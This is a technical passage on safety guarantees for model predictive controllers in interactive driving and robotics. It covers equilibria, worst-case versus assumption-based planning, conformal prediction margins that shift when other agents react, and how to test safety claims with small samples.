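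Two drivers who know all the costs can still choose different equilibria. In racing, the cars' software may even use different definitions of equilibrium. Liniger and Lygeros describe a situation in which the car behind can overtake. If the leader commits first, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium, it swerves slightly to block, and the follower stays behind. In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader drives straight and the follower overtakes. If the leader's software computes the Stackelberg equilibrium and the follower's computes the Nash equilibrium, the leader blocks while the follower overtakes. Their payoff table lists that combination as a collision, even though both programs solved their problems correctly.

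Repeatedly switching to the best reply does not always lead to an equilibrium, because race cars can go back and forth like the cars in the go-or-yield game. Liniger and Lygeros solve this with a "rule of the road" that the players agree on before the race. If there are several equilibria, the players use the one that is best for the leader. The rule works because both players know it and agree on who is leading. Right of way plays the same role at a real intersection, but drivers sometimes misread or ignore it.

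Other drivers may also be irrational, hostile or dishonest. A tired driver might brake for no reason, and an aggressive one might keep going because they expect an automated car to give way. The aggressive driver only delays an ego car that has a hard constraint based on foreseeable limits, but the two collide if the ego car's only protection is the prediction that a rational driver would yield. Liniger and Lygeros assumed that the cars reported their intentions truthfully, but acknowledge that a leader who wants to block could gain by misreporting them.

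### Sharing plans and keeping to them

The strongest assumption is that the other agents announce their plans and then carry them out. Under this assumption, a follower could in theory drive with no gap behind a leader that has announced it will keep its speed. As shown earlier, agents that exchange complete plans and take turns changing them can also guarantee recursive feasibility without computing an equilibrium.

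But no responsible driver can promise to keep their speed whatever happens. If a child runs into the road, the leader should brake, which voids the follower's guarantee just when it is needed. Messages can also arrive late, and a burst tyre can make a promised path impossible to follow.

Cars could instead commit to a braking limit. If the leader commits to braking no harder than 5 metres per second squared, the follower can reduce its gap from 4.75 metres to 1. But the leader's own stopping distance rises from 6.25 to 10 metres, an increase equal to the 3.75 metres removed from the gap. Such a commitment makes sense on a closed road where nothing can suddenly appear ahead, but it is dangerous near pedestrians.

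### The dispute over caution

Many researchers who use games regard worst-case planning as too cautious to be useful. Velasevic and colleagues argue that it ignores what is known about the other agents' goals and so leads to overly conservative behaviour. Liniger and Lygeros warn that a car that plans for its opponent's worst-case behaviour may race too defensively. In their simulations, cars made 857 overtakes in 500 races when both tried to avoid collisions, but only 113 when the leader ignored the car behind.

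Dense traffic supports their view best. Suppose the ego car wants to merge at 10 metres per second into a lane where everyone drives at the same speed. The ego car is 4 metres long and needs 4.75 metres to the car in front. The driver behind may take a second to react and then brake at 5 metres per second squared. To protect that driver, the ego car has to leave 10 metres behind it, even if it limits its own braking to 5 metres per second squared. It therefore needs a gap of 18.75 metres between the cars in front and behind. If drivers normally leave 12 metres, the ego car won't find such a gap unless somebody makes room.

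However, much of the complaint about worst-case planning applies to a poorly chosen worst case. In ordinary car following, planning for the worst case within foreseeable limits is not especially cautious. At 30 metres per second, with the same brakes and reaction time, the follower needs a gap of 36.75 metres behind a leader that brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared, well below the 60 metres of a two-second gap. With 36.75-metre gaps, a lane of 4-metre cars could carry about 2,650 vehicles an hour. If every follower allowed for a leader that stops instantly, the gap would be 93 metres and the lane would carry about 1,100.

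Hu and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulation. A car has to drive past a person crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres per second or a Segway rider moving at up to 8. The car observes the person and updates its belief about which type they are. Ordinary worst-case planning guards against both types for the whole manoeuvre. Hu and colleagues instead account for what the car will learn on the way. They assume that the person never makes a move that fits only types the car currently considers less than 20% likely. A type returns to the calculation as soon as its probability rises again.

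They ran 1,000 random trials in which people respected this assumption and 1,000 in which people could act like a type with a probability as low as 5%. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Policy | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Ignore types that are unlikely now | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
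| Worst case over both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Account for future learning | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

Accounting for future learning saved about 1.5 seconds per encounter and caused no failures while its assumption held. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often real people break the assumption. If 3.3% of the encounters that break it end in failure, keeping failures below one in a million encounters requires that no more than about one encounter in 33,000 breaks it. A developer would need a great deal of data on human behaviour to show this. The worst-case policy needs no such data beyond the two speed limits.

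Caution can also lower costs. Velasevic and colleagues simulated five connected agents in which the central one had to reach a target. When everyone behaved as predicted, protecting the central agent raised its cost from 2.45 to 4.51. When two of its neighbours turned against it, its cost was 9.18 with protection and 19.70 without. In some of their other games, moderate caution lowered the total cost even when everyone behaved as predicted, because each player did more of the shared work in case the others did too little. These games are small and have no collision constraints, so they are only weak evidence about traffic.

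A designer can use different assumptions in different parts of the controller. The game can shape the cost function while foreseeable limits define the collision constraint, as with predicted replies. In the merging example, the planner can expect a driver to make room, so the car signals and drives alongside a promising space, but it crosses the line only once the space has grown to 18.75 metres. If nobody makes room, the car loses time but does not force its way in. This will still be too slow in some traffic, and the designer then has to justify a less cautious limit explicitly, for example by showing how quickly drivers respond to a signalling car.

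### No collision, or no collision that is the ego agent's fault

A guarantee based on rules is usually weaker than a guarantee of no collision. Suppose the follower keeps the 4.75 metres that RSS requires, and the leader hits a fallen load and stops instantly. The follower crashes into it at 7.9 metres per second. The leader stopped faster than the agreed limit, so the follower is not at fault under the rules. A claim that the follower never causes a collision would still be true, although its passengers might be injured. The guarantee for a parked car, described earlier, is limited in the same way.

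The weaker claim is reasonable because no car can prevent every collision, so a standard of zero collisions would rule out all driving. Rules about fault also specify what each driver should do, which makes drivers more predictable to each other.

The danger is that a controller may stop avoiding collisions for which it would not be blamed. The racing simulations by Liniger and Lygeros contain a clear example. In the sequential game, only the car behind is responsible for avoiding a collision, and the leader drives as if it were alone. The car that started in front finished in front in 384 of 500 races, compared with 292 when both cars were responsible. It held its lead partly at the price of more collisions, and deeper ones. The collision probability was 0.0054 in the sequential game and 0.0046 in the cooperative one. (These figures cannot be shares of races, since 0.0054 of 500 is 2.7,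 so they probably count time steps.)

To prevent this behaviour, RSS gives drivers a duty to avoid collisions even when another driver has caused the danger. An MPC designer can apply the same principle by keeping the collision constraint active whoever has right of way. When another driver exceeds the assumed limits and no plan can guarantee safety, the controller should still choose the plan most likely to avoid a crash or reduce the speed of impact.

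The choice of limits also determines which collisions count as the ego agent's fault. Suppose a leader brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the ego agent hits it from behind. If the agreed braking limit is 8, the ego agent is at fault for keeping too small a gap. If the developer has set the limit at 5, the leader is at fault and the same collision doesn't count against the developer. To judge a claim of "no at-fault collisions", a reader therefore needs to know the numerical limits, who chose them, and how many other collisions occurred.

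## Probabilistic safety margins when the other agents react

A designer can choose limits on other agents' behaviour by judgement or from traffic rules, or derive a safety margin from forecast errors in past encounters. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns those errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It works with any forecaster, including a neural network, but it needs future encounters to resemble past ones, which is a problem when the other agents react to the ego agent.

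### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the designer accepts a failure rate of $\epsilon$. The recipe has five steps:

1. Run the controller in $K$ fresh encounters that were not part of the forecaster's training data.
2. For each encounter, record the largest distance between a forecast position and the position that the other agent actually reached.
3. Sort these $K$ errors from smallest to largest.
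4. Take the error with rank $\lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ as the margin $q$.
5. In the MPC problem, replace $\operatorname{dist}(x_k,\hat y_k)\ge d_{\min}$ with $\operatorname{dist}(x_k,\hat y_k)\ge d_{\min}+q$.

With 99 encounters and a 5% failure rate, the rank is $100\times0.95=95$, so the margin $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If a new encounter comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than $q$. Then the other agent is at most $q$ from its forecast position, and the true distance is at least $d_{\min}$.

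This argument relies on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new encounter with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities.

Small datasets give no usable margin. With 19 encounters, the rank is 19 and the margin is the largest error. With 18, the formula gives $19\times0.95=18.05$, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th error, so the margin is infinite. A finite margin for a failure rate of one in a million would need at least 999,999 encounters.

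Forecasts get worse further ahead, so designers usually compute a separate margin for each step of the horizon. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans paths for a robot that balances on a ball, enlarges each obstacle by the margin for that step. Its simplest forecaster assumes that obstacles keep a constant velocity.

### What the probability covers

A 95% guarantee for each time step is much weaker than a 95% guarantee for the whole run. If a run has 200 steps and the errors at different steps are independent, a 5% failure rate per step means the run has almost no chance of finishing without a failure. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) points out that many stochastic MPC methods still bound the probability of failure only for single steps.

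The recipe above needs only 19 encounters for a guarantee about the whole run because it uses the largest error in each encounter. Dividing the 5% equally among the 200 steps would require at least 3,999 encounters, because the rate for each step would be 0.025%.

Using a separate margin for each step of the horizon weakens the guarantee again, because each margin has its own chance of failing. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) get a joint guarantee in *When Environments Shift* by scaling the errors and taking the largest over all times, horizon steps and agents.

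The probability is also an average over encounters. Suppose 4% of drivers are distracted and always exceed the margin, while attentive drivers never do. The margin meets its target of failing in at most 5% of encounters, but it fails in every encounter with a distracted driver.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration datasets, and a designer usually has only one. With 99 encounters and a 5% target, about one dataset in a hundred gives a margin whose true failure rate is above 11%. More data or a higher rank reduces this risk.

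### How reactions break the guarantee

Suppose an engineer records 99 encounters using a controller with no safety margin, computes a 1-metre margin from them and adds it to the controller. The car now keeps further away from others, brakes earlier and yields more often. In response, pedestrians may cross more slowly, and drivers who used to wait may go first. The errors in predicting their motion change, so the 99 old encounters no longer represent the new ones.

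*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift because the controller itself changes the data. Any other change to the controller can have the same effect. For example, if an engineer retrains the terminal cost of IGT-MPC, the car may choose a different passing order, and the old margin's guarantee no longer holds.

Changes in other agents' behaviour are easier to handle when the car's safety margin does not cause them. Rahaman and colleagues consider conditions the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative network to produce synthetic encounters for the current density, compute a margin from these, and enlarge it to allow for differences between synthetic and real behaviour. This works because the density does not depend on the margin. When agents react to the car, each new margin changes their behaviour, so the margin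 must be computed again.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. In each round, they run the controller with the current margin, collect new encounters and compute the margin for the next round.

Suppose that the data collected while driving with a margin of $q$ metres always give a next margin of $0.6+0.5q$ metres. Starting from zero, the next margins are 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and 1.125 metres, and they approach 1.2. Driving with a margin of 1.2 metres gives 1.2 metres again, so that margin fits the behaviour it causes. If the slope is 2 instead of 0.5, the margins are 0.6, 1.8, 4.2 and 9 metres, and they keep growing until the planner cannot find a path.

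The general condition uses two Lipschitz constants. $L_{\text{MPC}}$ limits how much the distribution of encounters can change when the margin changes, and $L_{\text{CP}}$ limits how much the computed margin can change when the distribution changes. The margins converge to a single value if

$$L_{\text{MPC}}\cdot L_{\text{CP}}<1 .$$

Each round then shrinks the difference between any two starting distributions by at least this factor. The theorem assumes the margin is an exact function of the distribution, but a margin computed from a finite number of encounters still fluctuates a little.

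Binny and Dixit measure the change in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the trajectories have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They argue that $L_{\text{CP}}\le1$ under mild assumptions, but a margin based on a rank can be far more sensitive. Suppose the error is 0.2 metres in 95.5% of encounters and 2 metres in the rest, for example when a driver makes an unexpected turn. The 95% margin is then 0.2 metres. If one more encounter in a hundred has the large error, the average error rises by only 1.8 centimetres, but the margin rises to 2 metres, an increase 100 times as large.

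To steady the process, Binny and Dixit move only a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from the old margin to the new one. This changes a slope of $s$ to $1-\gamma+\gamma s$. A slope of 2 becomes $1+\gamma$, so smoothing slows the growth but cannot stop it. Smoothing can help when the margins overshoot in alternating directions. With a slope of $-1.5$, a fraction of 0.5 gives a slope of $-0.25$ and the margins settle, while a fraction of 0.9 gives $-1.25$ and the swings grow.

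The tests simulated vehicles that started on a circle and had to reach goals roughly opposite their starting points. With two agents, only the ego agent used a margin, and the target was for at most 15% of errors to exceed it. With three agents, all used margins, and the target was at most 10%. The one-time method calibrated once on 1,000 encounters, while the repeated methods used 250 in each of four rounds. A run succeeded if the ego agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

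| Method | Collisions, 2 agents | Errors beyond margin, 2 agents | Success, 2 agents | Collisions, 3 agents | Errors beyond margin, 3 agents | Success, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | – | 57% | 35.17% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.33% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.35% | 96.5% | 1% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration, retrained forecaster | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

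One calibration produced a margin that was far too large with two agents and far too small with three. The two-agent margin came from encounters in which the agents often collided. Once the ego agent kept its distance, the other agent drove almost straight and was probably easier to predict. Three cautious agents all swerved further from their paths, which probably made them harder to predict. A designer therefore cannot assume that ignoring reactions always makes a margin too small.

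Repeated calibration corrected both errors, although 11.03% is slightly above the 10% target, a difference that could easily be chance. With three agents, though, the margins did not really settle. They began to swing again when Binny and Dixit continued past their stopping point, and the swings were larger with less smoothing. Retraining the forecaster in every round gave the best results and steadier margins.

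The guarantee applies only once the margin has settled. With three agents and a retrained forecaster, 71.25% of errors exceeded the margin in the first calibrated round and 26.8% in the next. An engineer would have to run these rounds in simulation or on a closed track, where the other agents may not react as they do on a road.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study how much data such feedback requires in general, for example when a bank's lending rule affects who repays. Their constant $L$ limits how strongly the data can respond to a change in the predictor. If $L\ge1$, no method can guarantee valid and informative predictions in every such environment. If $L<1$, the amount of data needed is proportional to $1/(1-L)^2$, so it is 4 times the usual amount at $L=0.5$ and 100 times at $L=0.9$. They measure changes in the data differently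 from Binny and Dixit, so an engineer cannot use the slope of the margins as $L$. Still, strong reactions can greatly increase the data needed for calibration, even when the process converges.

### Keeping every update safe

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee that also holds during the updates. The car computes a plan with margin $r_j$, repeats it in many encounters, and computes a margin $q_j$ from the observed errors. Since $q_j$ is valid for the old plan, the method adds an allowance for how much a new plan could change the other agents' motion before the car uses it.

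The allowance relies on a sensitivity bound. If $y_t(\pi)$ is the other agents' state at time $t$ when the ego agent follows the input sequence $\pi$, then

$$\max_t\|y_t(\pi')-y_t(\pi)\|\;\le\;\beta_T\,\max_t\|u'_t-u_t\| .$$

So if no input changes by more than 0.1, no agent's state changes by more than $0.1\beta_T$ during the run. A further constant $L_U$ limits how much the plan changes when the margin changes. Their product $\kappa=\beta_TL_U$ limits how far the other agents can move for each metre of change in the margin. The next margin then has to satisfy

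$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

If $\kappa<1$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2mm] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j.\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the current margin is 2 metres, the data support a margin of 0.8 metres and $\kappa=0.25$. The next margin is 1.04 metres. This reduction of 0.96 metres can shift the other agents' states by up to $0.25 \times 0.96 = 0.24$ metres, which is the allowance added to 0.8.

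By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the next plan is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided a feasible plan exists. The calibration uses a higher rank than the basic recipe to allow for an unrepresentative calibration sample. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 encounters, it takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

This confidence applies to one update at a time. Over 20 updates, the 5% risks of a bad dataset can add up to 100%, so the theorem gives no assurance that all 20 are safe. Setting $\delta=0.0025$ for each update would limit the total risk to 5% and raise the rank only to 955.

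The process also needs a safe initial margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any plan the ego agent might use, which brings back worst-case assumptions for the first round.

### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first case study, a car has to pass a pedestrian who walks at 0.5 units per second and moves away when the car comes near. The forecast deliberately ignores this reaction. The car must stay 0.8 units away from the pedestrian, with a target of 90% safety. The margin shrank from its large starting value and settled at about 0.78 units. The pedestrian stayed within the predicted region at the target rate throughout.

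Without the allowance for reactions, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the margin settled. Two methods that never updated their calibration kept a smaller margin of about 0.54 units, and their share also fell almost to zero. This pedestrian can leave the region without a collision, since it moves away from the car.

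In the second study, a quadcopter flew among five others. The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 metres after one update and to about 1 metre after five. The quadcopter made better progress towards its goal and there were no collisions, but there were none with the simpler methods either. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among agents like themselves, so this study does not show that the extra allowance prevents collisions.

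The quadcopter study also used $\kappa=0.6$, although the convergence theorem requires $\kappa<1/3$. The limit is this strict because of rounds in which the margin has to grow. In those rounds, the theorem's bound multiplies the distance from the settled margin by $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which is 3 at $\kappa=0.6$. When the margin shrinks, the factor is $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.75. The study's margin started high and shrank, which explains why it could settle even though $\kappa$ exceeded the theorem's limit.

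### Where the assumptions fail

Both methods assume that a small change in the margin causes a small change in behaviour. This assumption fails when the passing order flips. Suppose the ego car goes first with a margin of 1.00 metres but yields with a margin of 1.01 metres, and this switch moves the other car by 5 metres. The other car then shifts by 500 metres per metre of margin, while the update formula requires $\kappa$ to be below 1.

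A designer can avoid the jump by fixing the passing order in another part of the controller and calibrating a separate margin for each order. If the controller switches to an order with no calibration data, it has to start again from a large margin.

The sensitivity constants are also hard to obtain. The formula for $\beta_T$ compounds small effects at every time step, so its value grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In the 50-step pedestrian study, the formula gives about 190 even if the car and pedestrian never come closer than 0.8 units. With that value, a change of 0.1 in the car's speed could move the pedestrian by 19 units. But the pedestrian's reaction speed is at most 1 unit per second, so reacting can move it at most 5 units over the five-second run.

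Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from data instead, by trying several margins and measuring the steepest change in the other agents' paths. In a simulator, an engineer can replay the same pedestrian with the same random choices under two plans. A real pedestrian crosses only once with the same intentions, so real data mix the effect of the plan with differences between people.

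The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also plans in open loop, so the car keeps to its inputs even if the pedestrian steps into its path. Their bound for fixed input sequences doesn't cover an MPC controller, whose inputs differ from one encounter to the next. Binny and Dixit allow replanning, but their guarantee holds only after the margin settles, not during the earlier updates.

### A valid margin can still leave no plan

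If the planner finds a plan at every step, the margin for the next time step is enough to prevent collisions, because the car applies only the first input before replanning. It is difficult to ensure that a plan always exists. Rahaman and colleagues assume in their safety theorem that one always exists, as does *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025).

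A correct margin does not ensure that the old plan is still allowed when the forecast is updated. Ignoring the cars' lengths, suppose another car will be at 20 metres along the road in one second. The current forecast is 19 metres with a margin of 1, so the planner avoids the stretch from 18 to 20 and plans to be at 20.5. The next forecast for the same instant is 20.8 metres with a margin of 0.8, which blocks the stretch from 20 to 21.6. Both forecasts are within their margins of the car's true position, but the second blocks the old plan.

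Intersecting each new region with the old one, as before, also works here, but only if both margins hold. This requires a joint guarantee over all forecasts, like the one from Rahaman and colleagues. The plan must still end in a safe set. Because the intersection changes how the car drives, the engineer has to calibrate the margin with the intersection in place.

Researchers have already combined conformal margins with recursive feasibility for the ego agent's own errors. In *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) compute margins for random disturbances before the run starts. Like the tube method described earlier, their planner uses feedback to keep the system near a path planned without disturbances. Each new plan starts from the next point on that path instead of from the measured state. The limits for each instant never change,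 so the shifted plan remains feasible when a terminal set is used. Liu and colleagues use a similar scheme for nonlinear systems, with an analytical bound on the disturbances instead of conformal prediction.

This works because the disturbances do not depend on the plan. These proofs therefore cover wind or an uneven road, but not another driver who reacts, because that driver's deviation from the forecast depends on the plan.

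### Forecasts that become more certain

*Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves recursive feasibility by assuming that forecasts become more certain as the encounter unfolds. A Gaussian mixture represents several possible manoeuvres, such as turning or going straight, each with its own probability, average position and spread. A chance constraint requires the ego car to avoid collisions with at least a chosen probability.

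In one dimension, suppose a manoeuvre has average position $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the ego car must stay beyond $m+\Gamma\sigma$. The number $\Gamma$ depends on the allowed risk. The old plan remains feasible if every update satisfies

$$|m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}}|\le\Gamma\,(\sigma_{\text{old}}-\sigma_{\text{new}}),$$

because $m_{\text{new}}+\Gamma\sigma_{\text{new}}$ then cannot exceed $m_{\text{old}}+\Gamma\sigma_{\text{old}}$. For example, dividing a total risk of 5% over ten steps gives $\Gamma\approx2.58$. If the standard deviation falls from 1 metre to 0.6, the average may move by up to 1.03 metres.

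The full proof uses a tightened constraint that covers the spread in every direction, and it assumes that the number of possible manoeuvres never increases. It also applies only to a shrinking horizon, where every plan runs to the end of the same manoeuvre, such as a turn. Each new plan is one step shorter than the last, so the proof never has to add a step to the previous plan. After the manoeuvre, the car still needs a terminal set to continue safely.

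Ren and colleagues first simulated lane changes with artificial forecasts that satisfied these assumptions, and the planner always stayed feasible. They then used forecasts from Trajectron++, a neural network, in a driving simulator. These forecasts often violated the assumptions because the predicted positions of turning cars shifted a lot between updates, and the spread sometimes grew.

The experiments compared the tightened planner with an ordinary chance-constrained planner and a contingency planner, which computes several plans with the same first step, each avoiding only some of the possible manoeuvres. Each planner was tested in 100 trials at a T-intersection with one other car and 100 at a star-shaped intersection with two.

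| Planner | Feasible throughout, T-intersection | Feasible throughout, star-shaped intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 92% |
| Tightened, with the feasibility theorem | 85% | 0% |
| Contingency | 97% | 95% |

The planner with the feasibility theorem found feasible plans least often, because its tighter constraint ruled out more plans and the forecasts violated the theorem's assumptions. The contingency planner has no such theorem but did best. However, its slowest solves averaged 14.1 seconds at the T-intersection, where it needed a new plan every half second.

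Ren and colleagues report a collision rate of zero for every planner that completed its runs. But they calculated this rate by sampling the other cars' positions from the forecasts, so it does not show whether the forecasts were accurate. The forecasts also do not account for how the other cars might respond to the ego car's plan.

A designer can instead use the probabilistic margin in the ordinary plan and get recursive feasibility from the stored escape plan of Brüdigam and colleagues, which does not depend on the margin.

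## Testing the controller and checking a safety claim

A proof covers only situations that satisfy its assumptions, so engineers have to test how the controller behaves in the others. The order of the tests matters because if engineers change several conditions at once and the car crashes, they will not know which change was responsible.

Before testing, the team should write down the exact safety claim, the assumed limits on other agents' behaviour, and how many failures it will accept. Otherwise, the team may be tempted to dismiss a failure afterwards as an unrealistic case.

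### Removing favourable conditions

Published tests often give the controller perfect forecasts, opponents that run the same controller, exact knowledge of every agent's state, and a simulation that pauses while the solver runs. The team should first reproduce the published result, then replace these conditions one at a time from the same starting states. It can then compare each new run with an earlier one that differs in only one condition.

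A test of IGT-MPC's forecasts would repeat all 800 intersection runs with a constant-velocity forecast. Kim repeated only one run this way. If failures increase, the controller depends on shared plans. If they do not, the simple forecast is good enough for the simulated drivers, but real drivers may be less predictable. Kim's runs start with both cars at rest in the first half of the approach, which leaves them time to settle the passing order. Some new runs should start with the cars at full speed and close to the crossing.

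To test how much the controller depends on known states, the team can add noise, delays and missed detections. A tracking delay of 0.2 seconds misplaces a car travelling at 5 metres per second by 1 metre. Papuc and colleagues assumed that each drone knew its opponent's position, velocity and acceleration, and 12 motion-capture cameras made this nearly true in their flights. A good way to study slow solvers is to repeat their tests with paused, delayed and running clocks, ideally on the computer that the vehicle will carry.

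The last test in this group combines all the replacements. Suppose the planner keeps 1.2 metres of spare clearance, and a late plan and a forecast error would each use up 1 metre. The car passes when either error occurs alone but fails when both occur together.

### Traffic that drives differently

Testing against different opponents can change the result substantially. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy control every car. The policies almost never caused a collision with their own copies, but they caused about ten times as many collisions in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for staying in lane behind the car ahead. Further training did not steadily reduce that number. IGT-MPC could have a similar weakness that its published intersection tests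 do not reveal.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in eight kinds of traffic, using 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings. A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane keeping. The table gives some of the average scores, out of 100.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | Replayed recordings | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
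|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, with constant-velocity forecasts | 24.1 | 29.2 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| Self-play policy | 45.1 | 59.5 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| Hybrid of the two | 57.1 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 39.1 |

Cautious traffic was the hardest for the rule-based planner, because yielding cars blocked its way and it could not change lanes. A test with only aggressive opponents would not have revealed this problem. The choice of scenes also affected the planner's score, which was 63.9 in randomly chosen scenes with IDM traffic.

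More realistic traffic can reverse the ranking of two planners. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, with cars controlled by a learned model. On a set of difficult scenes, a rule-based planner's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while a learned planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The recorded human driving scored 68.8 among IDM cars but 85.9 among the learned ones, which suggests that the IDM cars were responding unnaturally. However, the learned planner and the learned traffic both imitate human recordings, so part of the planner's gain may come from driving among cars that behave like those in its training data.

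*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a study by Hagedorn and colleagues (2025), which also found that IDM traffic makes planners look too good and changes their ranking. The 2026 paper adds that some benchmark scores reward staying close to the recorded human's path. An MPC planner that drives safely but differently from the human can lose points, so the team should inspect the individual scores as well as the total.

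A sensible minimum is to test the controller against replayed, IDM and learned traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) did with a game-theoretic planner. Pedestrians need separate tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan left pedestrians and cyclists non-reactive because their behaviour is hard to model, and Distelzweig and colleagues also replay them from recordings.

Comparing plans with recorded traffic that can't respond to them takes much less computation but can't replace these tests. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between a planner's average distance from the recorded path and its score in reactive simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems and found a rank correlation of 0.45 between their collision scores on recordings and their success in simulation.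 With only eight systems, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Opponents that break the assumption

The next tests should deliberately break the assumption about other agents, in at least four ways:

- **A different passing order.** In IGT-MPC, giving two facing cars that both turn left the same sign in their role codes would show what happens when they disagree about who goes first.
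- **Late braking.** Suppose the ego car goes first and relies on another car to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The other car is 10 metres from the conflict point, travelling at 5 metres per second, and needs 6.25 metres to stop. Its driver can wait at most 0.75 seconds. After a one-second delay, the car reaches the conflict point at 2.2 metres per second. Trying delays from 0 to 2 seconds would show where the controller starts to fail.
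- **Inattention.** Replayed traffic is a cheap version of this test, because the cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego car does. It also produces false alarms, for example when a replayed car drives into the back of an ego car that has stopped well ahead of it.
- **Hostility.** An optimiser can choose the opponent's inputs to bring the cars as close together as possible.

The team should separate runs in which the opponent stayed within the stated limits from runs in which it did not. A single collision while the opponent is within the limits shows that the guarantee or its implementation is wrong. Collisions in the other runs do not contradict the guarantee, but they and their impact speeds are worth recording because they show how badly the controller fails.

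These tests cannot give a failure rate for real roads, since nobody knows how often real drivers behave like the chosen opponents. A search that finds no collision is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed one.

### What to record

Collisions are too rare to be the only measure, so the team should also record, at every step, the smallest distance between agents, the slack in each safety constraint, any use of the fallback plan, the solve time, the chosen passing order and whether each agent stayed inside its forecast region.

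The lane-changing controller in Kim's dissertation has a safe-distance constraint with slack, which lets the controller violate it if necessary so that the problem stays solvable when a car ahead brakes suddenly. All three connected vehicles completed their lane changes in 57 of 200 simulated scenes, compared with 27 under a simpler strategy. The study measured completed lane changes and the time they took, which don't show how often a vehicle came closer than the safe distance.

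Average solve times can also hide late plans. If 1% of plans arrive late, independently of one another, a 15-second run with 150 plans has a 78% chance of at least one late plan. In practice, late plans tend to cluster in crowded scenes, so the team should also record the longest series of consecutive late plans and check that the fallback plan covers it.

### What small counts can show

A perfect record in a small test is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

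$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

The first two rows below give two-sided 95% intervals, and the others give one-sided bounds.

| Result | Rate that the result supports |
|---|---|
| 97 feasible runs in 100 | 91.5% to 99.4% feasible |
| 9 losses of feasibility in 800 runs | 0.5% to 2.1% |
| No gridlock in 100 runs | Gridlock in at most about 3% |
| No gridlock in 800 runs | Gridlock in at most about 0.4% |
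| Eight wins in eight flights | Wins in more than about 69% |
| No failures in 30,000 runs | Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 |

The figures for 800 runs apply to an equal mix of IGT-MPC's eight scenarios, which a real intersection is unlikely to have.

These calculations also require independent runs. Repeating a run from the same starting state in a simulator without randomness adds no information, and neighbouring time steps are not independent. SHIELD, the constraint-removal method described earlier, had no collisions in 25,000 planning steps, but those steps came from just over 150 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one run, the result supports a collision rate below about 2% per scenario. The final test also needs new starting states, because the team may have tuned the controller to the old ones.

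Small differences between controllers are just as uncertain. Suppose controller A fails from three of 100 starts and controller B fails from one of the other 97. If the two were equally good, four failures would split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time.

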